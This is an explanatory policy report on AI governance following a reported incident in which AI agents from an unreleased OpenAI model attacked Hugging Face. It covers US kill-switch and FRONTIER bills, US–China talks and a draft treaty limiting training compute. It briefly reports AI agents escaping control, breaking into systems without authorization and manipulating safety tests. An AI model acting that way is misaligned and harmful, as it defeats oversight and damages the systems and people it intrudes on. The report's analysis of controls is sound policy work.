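Members of both parties introduced two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let officials order a shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a whole system of supervision.

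| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer others a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for the biggest |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if lives are in imminent danger |
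| Who can order a stop | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Grounds | A serious incident has occurred | A present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Highest fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

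Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the government. This requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The report would have to disclose any important restrictions the company placed on the verifier's access. By comparison, METR's researchers got six days in OpenAI's offices and a list of seven questions.

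The two bills would probably have worked very differently in July. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that happen during "structured testing", and it covers systems that companies offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test and mostly from an unreleased model. So the Act, which Congress received two days after the announcement, might not have covered the incident.

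The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development. However, the 72-hour period begins only when the developer has reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The bill lists loss of control as such an incident but does not define loss of control, and on 5 July OpenAI's leaders thought they were dealing with a faulty software store. Representative Subramanyam has been trying to add containment rules to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

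Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and its author, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets and unfinished bills expire. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November, one of its two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive and allowing officials to order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The other author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, so a stronger bill has a better chance in 2027, though President Trump could still veto it.

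### Staff, money and access

The power to examine models is of little use without people who can examine them. The table compares three AI bodies with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The figures are approximate and mostly date from 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 125, for the whole AI Act | €46.5 million at launch | Legal right to examine models since August 2026 |
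| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million | By agreement with companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably a few dozen | $10 million in 2024 | By agreement with companies |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | Over $900 million | Inspectors based at every plant |

The nuclear regulator has about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 commercial reactors. At least two inspectors work full-time at every plant, and the owner has to give them an office and let them go where they like. Companies pay nearly all the regulator's costs through fees. The FRONTIER Act would also charge AI developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

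The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three AI bodies, but only a small unit supervises the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Britain's institute has tested more than 30 models and employs people whom the companies would like to hire, but any company could choose to stop cooperating with it. The American centre might grow quickly. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The yearly average would be ten times the centre's 2024 budget and about a ninth of the nuclear regulator's.

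Staff numbers alone probably understate the difference, because a reactor changes little from year to year and engineers understand its physics, whereas developers update AI models almost weekly. In December 2026 the UK institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Capture, politics and lost innovation

A regulator can end up serving the industry it supervises, which economists call capture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA officials did. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. The knowledge gap is at least as wide in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast. The Illinois law is the one that requires audits, so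 the companies' involvement doesn't prove capture, but it does mean they had a say in what the auditors will check.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, instead of relying on a single regulator. He argues that a central agency would adapt too slowly. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

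Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the FRONTIER Act, which also relies on private verifiers, has some good ones. Under the bill, officials could order a second assessment at any time, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of their better reasons to be careful.

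Politicisation is a more immediate worry. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use a kill switch. A federal judge has ruled that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions, so the administration could plausibly issue a "safety" order against a company that has annoyed the president.

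Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to give reasons for each order, send it to Congress within three days and prove the case at a hearing if the company asked for one. No other law could be used to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. An order like the one against Fable 5 would have needed evidence of a risk on that scale, which would have been hard to find if Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing. But officials could still cite a different reason, such as the risk of foreign spies using the model.

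These protections would also be slow. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide after a company asked for a hearing, and courts could not review the first 45 days of an order except on constitutional grounds. Fable 5 was back after 18 days, so the episode could have ended before anyone outside the Commerce Department ruled on it.

Rasser's proposal for a permanent review agency, established by law, is better suited to that problem. Such an agency could agree on test methods in advance and have staff ready to check a claim like Amazon's within days. It would still need some independence from the White House. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, but President Trump still dismissed one of them in June 2025. A permanent agency would make political orders harder to issue and easier to criticise, but it couldn't prevent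 them entirely.

The industry's main objection is economic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It is an argument against having fifty different sets of rules, not against supervising a few frontier developers. The group's president, Matt Schruers, worries about small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026), but hardly any small business trains a model with 10^26 operations.

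Nuclear power provides a better argument for the industry. The American regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Weak demand and high costs were partly responsible, but so was the regulator's incentive to be cautious, since it is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for power stations. An AI regulator would have the same incentive, which is a good reason to give it deadlines and limit its authority to the most capable models.

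The FRONTIER Act takes the second precaution too far. Officials could raise its threshold but never lower it. The lowest estimate Barnett collects is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and its developer would be exempt. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

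### When switching off costs too much

These powers work only if officials are willing to use them. Slow drift can make them unwilling, as with the imagined electricity company that could not have switched off its AI without blacking out a region. If a benefits office has used AI to cut its caseworkers from 1,000 to 100, switching the system off would leave enough staff to handle only a tenth of the claims, and nine families in ten would miss their payments. A regulator who found a serious flaw would probably leave the system on and ask for a repair.

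Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does most of this work, institutions can more easily ignore people's wishes, much as governments that live on oil revenue can. Competition pushes institutions to keep replacing people with AI, and the effects reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence the laws that govern it.

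A critic could reply that people would still own the companies and have the vote, and that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them about the danger. The critic could add that societies depend completely on electricity without having lost control of it. That comparison is limited, because engineers understand the grid and can repair it, while nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its decisions. It is very uncertain whether all of humanity would lose its influence, but staff cuts over time are enough for an agency to lose the practical ability to switch off its own systems.

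Current laws barely address this. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some that help run electricity and water supplies. The person overseeing such a system must be able to stop it, but there may be nobody who can do its work afterwards. The EU has also postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

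The Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider the disruption that a shutdown could cause, and whether to require a way to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. Such a requirement is a good idea, but officials would not have to impose it, and it would bind only the AI company, which cannot make a water company keep its engineers.

The FRONTIER Act could even make drift worse. It accepts a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As a country comes to depend more on a model, the benefit of keeping it running grows, and so does the risk the law would allow.

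Governments are meanwhile encouraging dependence on AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Trump's June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves against hackers. These institutions probably need the tools, but may be unable to operate without them in a few years.

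Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have an exit plan for every technology supplier that supports a critical function. A government could require the same of any essential service that uses AI, and make it rehearse the plan, as American nuclear plants rehearse emergencies every two years. For example, an electricity company could be required to balance its grid by hand for one day a year to test whether its staff still can.

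## US–China talks, UN appeals and public support

A government can enforce rules like these only on companies within its jurisdiction. If American officials held back a model while they tested it, Chinese developers could keep working, and American developers could do the same if China slowed its own companies. In 2026 the two governments resumed talks about AI risks. By December they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents, but neither had agreed to slow AI development.

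### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and China had little earlier work on AI to build on. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* mentions a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Talks resumed under Trump only after he and Xi agreed to launch them during his visit to China in mid-May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

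The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* names the two people in charge, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade talks. Xi then made a state visit, and on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the results. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same points in nearly the same words, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments said the next session would be in November.

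Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. In the Chinese account, which Rediff (2026) quotes, Xi said only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

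Nobody has explained what the military promise would require. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 promise covered much less, but both governments put it in writing. The leaders were also able to agree on a text in Shenzhen the same day, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

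It is unclear whether the November session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reports that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. By 5 December there seems to have been no public confirmation that they met and no announcement of a cancellation. Two days before the planned date, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. If the session was postponed, the tariff plan is a plausible reason, because the same two men run both the AI and trade talks. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

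### What the incident channel would need

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreed text defines an "incident" and who would staff the channel on each side.

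Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one reason to use the planned US–China incident channel would be an AI agent entering the other country's websites without authorisation. He tells VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general rule, and OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a health portal. If the portal had been in Shanghai, Chinese officials might have found the intrusion first, traced it to American servers and called US officials who knew nothing about it.

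Officials on both sides seem to understand what is missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, sets out three aims for the two governments at the November session: to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control; to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if someone fails to report; and to let more countries take part. Bessent said in September that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In November he said he also wanted to exchange methods for testing models before release. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that duties before release are the natural next subject, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong.

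### Trump's brakes and Xi's human control

Trump and Xi describe their aims differently. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". Afterwards he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thinks China wants to stop American progress because the United States leads by at least a year. Xi said at the White House that both countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control".

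Xi's words sound more cautious, but he did not offer to slow down either. Earlier in September, China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower development as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026) report this in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* and attribute it partly to China's fear that the United States wants to contain its economy. They think the position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Asia Times (2026) describes suspicion among Chinese state media and commentators who thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing the race.

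In November both sides sounded a little more willing. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay suggests that people near the leadership take the danger seriously, though it is not a statement of policy.

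### Why two worried governments might still race

A simple game with invented numbers shows how two governments can both fear losing control of AI and race anyway. If both hold back, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whether one government races or both do, there is a probability *p* of losing control of AI, which gives each of them minus 20.

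A government that races alone can expect 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is 5 − 25*p*. Joint restraint is worth 3, so racing alone is worse than joint restraint once *p* exceeds 2/25, or 8 per cent.

If the other side is racing anyway, however, racing gives 1 − 21*p* and holding back gives −20*p*. Racing is better by 1 − *p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. This is because holding back would leave the government behind without reducing the danger.

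The last column of the table shows how sure a government must be that the other will hold back before holding back is its own best choice. When *p* is above 8 per cent, the required probability equals (1 − *p*)/(24*p* − 1).

| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Holding back never pays |
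| 5% | 3 | 3.75 | −0.05 | −1 | Holding back never pays |
| 10% | 3 | 2.5 | −1.1 | −2 | 64% |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | −3.2 | −4 | 21% |

Below 8 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. Above 8 per cent, it becomes an assurance game, in which each government wants to hold back if the other does but has difficulty being sure that it will. Wagman (2026) describes the same problem without the numbers in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*.

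A government needs much less confidence in its rival when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 10 per cent. Evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for trust, but only if both governments accept it. If Washington puts the risk at 20 per cent but believes that Beijing puts it at 5, it should expect Beijing to race, so it should race too. This makes the *Qiushi* essay more important than its lack of legal force suggests, and it is a good reason to start the talks by agreeing on a definition of serious risks.

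The result depends on debatable assumptions. The game treats the two governments as equals, but Trump expects to win. Someone who for that reason valued a two-sided race at 4 instead of 1 would prefer it to joint restraint until the risk passed about 4 per cent. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added an independent risk, a government that held back would remove nearly half of the total risk. Holding back would then be the better choice, even against a racing rival, once the risk from each passed 1/21, or about 5 per cent. People who want their own country to pause first need to assume something like this independent risk.

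Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the US and China agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a limit on the speed of AI development. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more skilful attempts by AI to manipulate safety tests. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. The two governments would not have to trust each other, but they would need a good chance of detecting cheating, and a draft treaty describes how they could do so.

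### Calls for a slowdown from inside the companies

By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development, which many people could support without agreeing on when to use it.

That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for action inside companies, then between companies and governments, and eventually between countries, including China. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies. According to Leicht and Singer, his plan still lacked an agreed industry measure of "paced" development, a settled way to check it, and the support of some developers. The government might also have to relax antitrust law, which can stop competitors from agreeing to hold back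 a product.

Amodei went further on 30 November, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable AI. But its smaller-scale research would continue, and so would its competitors' work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On that estimate, one leading company can hardly slow the field by itself.

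Bessent replies to such appeals that the laboratories are responsible for their own agents and can slow down whenever they like. He is right that they don't need permission to delay a training run. But a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, as a government does, and its investors may be less patient than voters.

### The appeal at the United Nations

World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly in the week of Xi's visit. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the events for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter rules. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément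 Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Such appeals are not binding, and countries like Finland and Norway give up little by supporting them because they have no frontier developer of their own to restrain. Their support will mean more if they are willing to make sacrifices for it, for example by keeping a popular but untested model out of their own markets.

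### Whether worried voters change anything

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

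These answers are weaker evidence of public support for restraint than they look. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are "somewhat" concerned with those who are "very" concerned, and somebody can be somewhat concerned about human survival but still vote on the price of food. A person may think AI is developing too fast because of its effects on jobs or schools and have no view on losing control of it. Nor can a politician tell from either answer whether that person would accept slower growth, or a Chinese lead, in exchange for a pause.

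Voters do act against the industry when it affects them locally. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Such votes may slow the growth of computing power in some places without giving anyone a mandate for a treaty.

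Public concern has had less effect on federal law. A few states have passed safety laws, but the bills in Congress were still pending in early December. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In November she wrote that this "can't wait until 2027" when sharing an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that warned against handing society over to AI. Calls from technology executives reportedly helped delay Trump's executive order in May. A small group that cares intensely about a rule and has direct access to the president will often prevail over a large majority that is only fairly worried.

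The opponents also have serious arguments. Bessent says AI-driven attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Defenders do need capable models, as Hugging Face found in July, although the model it used to analyse the attack was Chinese. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so an American pause might encourage it to try harder. Companies that call for a slower race may also hope to protect their lead. Wagman thinks this suspicion was reasonable before the summer's incidents but is much harder to justify now.

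Bessent's argument is weakest when the danger comes from the defenders' own models. For example, a larger American lead would not have stopped the American AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### A standards body and conditional market access

Some proposals would require less of Washington and Beijing. Trager (2026), an Oxford specialist in AI governance, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an international body that would set safety standards and judge whether each country's laws meet them. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which leads international work against money laundering.

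The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. It assesses governments rather than inspecting banks, and puts those that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members then require banks to take extra care with customers in blacklisted countries. A bank that makes a mistake risks fines in the billions and losing the relationships it needs to handle dollars, so many stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

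An AI body could work in a similar way:

- Ministers or heads of government would found it by declaration and adopt common standards. These might require outside safety evaluations, or allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it.
- The body would read each member's laws, which are public, and list the countries that fell short. It could also collect data from the cloud companies that supply frontier developers.
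- Members could refuse to trade in AI with listed countries. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and South Korea could withhold memory.

Trager thinks governments could set this up within months. He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, so such a body can also react quickly.

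The comparison with banking works less well for the two most important members. The FATF's lists are effective largely because banks need access to dollars. Nothing yet gives an AI body similar leverage over the United States, which designs the leading chips. The Netherlands and South Korea could do serious harm by withholding chipmaking machines and memory from American companies, but they depend on American customers and on the American military for their defence. Checking laws is also easier than checking conduct. A country could require companies to report escaped agents, but a company might still not notice one for weeks. Blacklisting does not stop a determined state either. North Korea laundered money through Tornado Cash despite being on the FATF's black list.

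In an article summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. The countries would also share laboratories and an incident-tracking system, and agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The plan does not require Trump or Xi to sign an agreement. A developer that wanted revenue from these markets would have to run the tests, and could then offer the results to other markets at little extra cost.

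The countries involved would have to be willing to go without a model that failed, which could be hard for governments whose citizens like the technology. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. The US might also respond to a ban on an American model with tariffs. If the EU alone refused failed models, a developer might release its best model everywhere else first.

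Market access also gives foreign governments little influence over a model that a company keeps for its own research. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, and OpenAI did not need permission from the Indian or Japanese government to test it in its data centre. Foreign governments could try to gain influence by refusing all of a company's products unless auditors could also examine its internal models. That would be a much bigger demand, and many businesses in their countries already depend on those products.

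## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence and how compliance would be checked

A treaty that limited training would cover even models that companies never sell. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft of one in November 2025, with 15 articles and a commentary. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so much better than people at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test a model before it exists, so the draft limits the computing power, chips and research that go into making one.

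The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would count chips, approve training runs and send inspectors. The restrictions would stay in place until alignment researchers had succeeded consistently for many years and experts agreed that their methods worked, which might take decades.

### The limits on training

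The rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Further training of a finished model is illegal above 10^23 operations, even if the model existed before the agreement.

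The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the level in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, because nobody could recall the public copies, but they could not improve them much.

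Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number to allow for error and better algorithms. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show inspectors the code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities.

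### Moving the chips to places that inspectors can watch

Nobody could enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are, so the draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of that size, running at half its top speed, would reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in a week and the upper limit of 10^24 in two years.

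Each government would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters. Big data centres could stay where they are but would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a shared site and use them over the internet. Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and the Council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

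Sixteen H100s also have enough memory for one copy of a leading open-weight model, so the agreement would let anyone with half a million dollars run one without being monitored. Scher and colleagues accepted this because they thought the models of 2025 were safe to run. That judgement has been harder to defend since the order against Fable 5.

### Research that would become illegal

Better algorithms can produce a more capable model on the same chips, so the draft also restricts research. The restricted areas include methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, and ways of spreading one training run across many small sites. They also include the design and manufacture of better AI chips, so Nvidia could keep selling its current products but might not get permission to develop faster ones. Officials would prohibit some work in these areas and supervise the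 rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

The closest American precedent for a ban on publishing AI algorithms is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. After the 1990s rulings on encryption code, such a ban would certainly face a First Amendment challenge.

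To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to the forbidden areas. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

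Interviews may reveal less than this suggests. The draft allows a researcher's government to supervise the interview, and a Chinese engineer is unlikely to tell American officials about a secret project while her government listens. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

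### Starting in stages

Because no government would sign this today, Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. The next steps would be secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most dangerous systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before the full agreement took effect. During the halt, researchers would work on alignment and governments would prepare for the social effects of superintelligence, with the aim of building it safely in the last stage.

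The incident channel that the US and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 resembles one item from the second stage. Neither government has promised to report its most dangerous systems or its large training runs to the other.

### Finding hidden chips

Owners would first have to declare their chip clusters. Officials would then compare the declarations with sales records from chip and server makers. If Nvidia's records showed 5,000 chips going to a company that had declared 3,000, inspectors would ask where the other 2,000 were.

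Satellites would be used to find large buildings that give off a lot of heat and the power lines that supply them. An aluminium smelter needs about as much electricity as a big data centre, so inspectors might visit every smelter to check that it didn't house a hidden data centre. They could also interview the people who build and cool data centres. Police would pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers, at least in their own country.

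The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates, which again assume that the chips run at half their top speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Target date for finding it | Useful methods for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
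| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, visits, watching the black market |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, visits, watching the black market |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, watching the black market |

The target dates are early enough only for the smallest cluster in each group. Officials would have ten days to find a cluster of 9,000 chips, which could pass the ceiling of 10^24 operations in 31 hours. This is less serious than it looks, because a model trained with 10^24 operations would be no larger than many that already exist, and the same cluster would need over four months to reach 10^26. A bigger problem is that the search for the smallest clusters would take two years, although the treaty text gives governments 120 days to find all of them.

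Small clusters are also where sales records are least reliable, because smuggled chips disappear from them.

If one country suspected a hidden site in another, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, though no member has ever requested one.

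The draft partly compensates for the veto by giving the American and Chinese governments all the technical body's information and encouraging both to keep spying. This may be enough to detect a large project, but a suspicion may damage trust as much as proof of cheating if nobody can check it on site.

### Checking what the chips are doing

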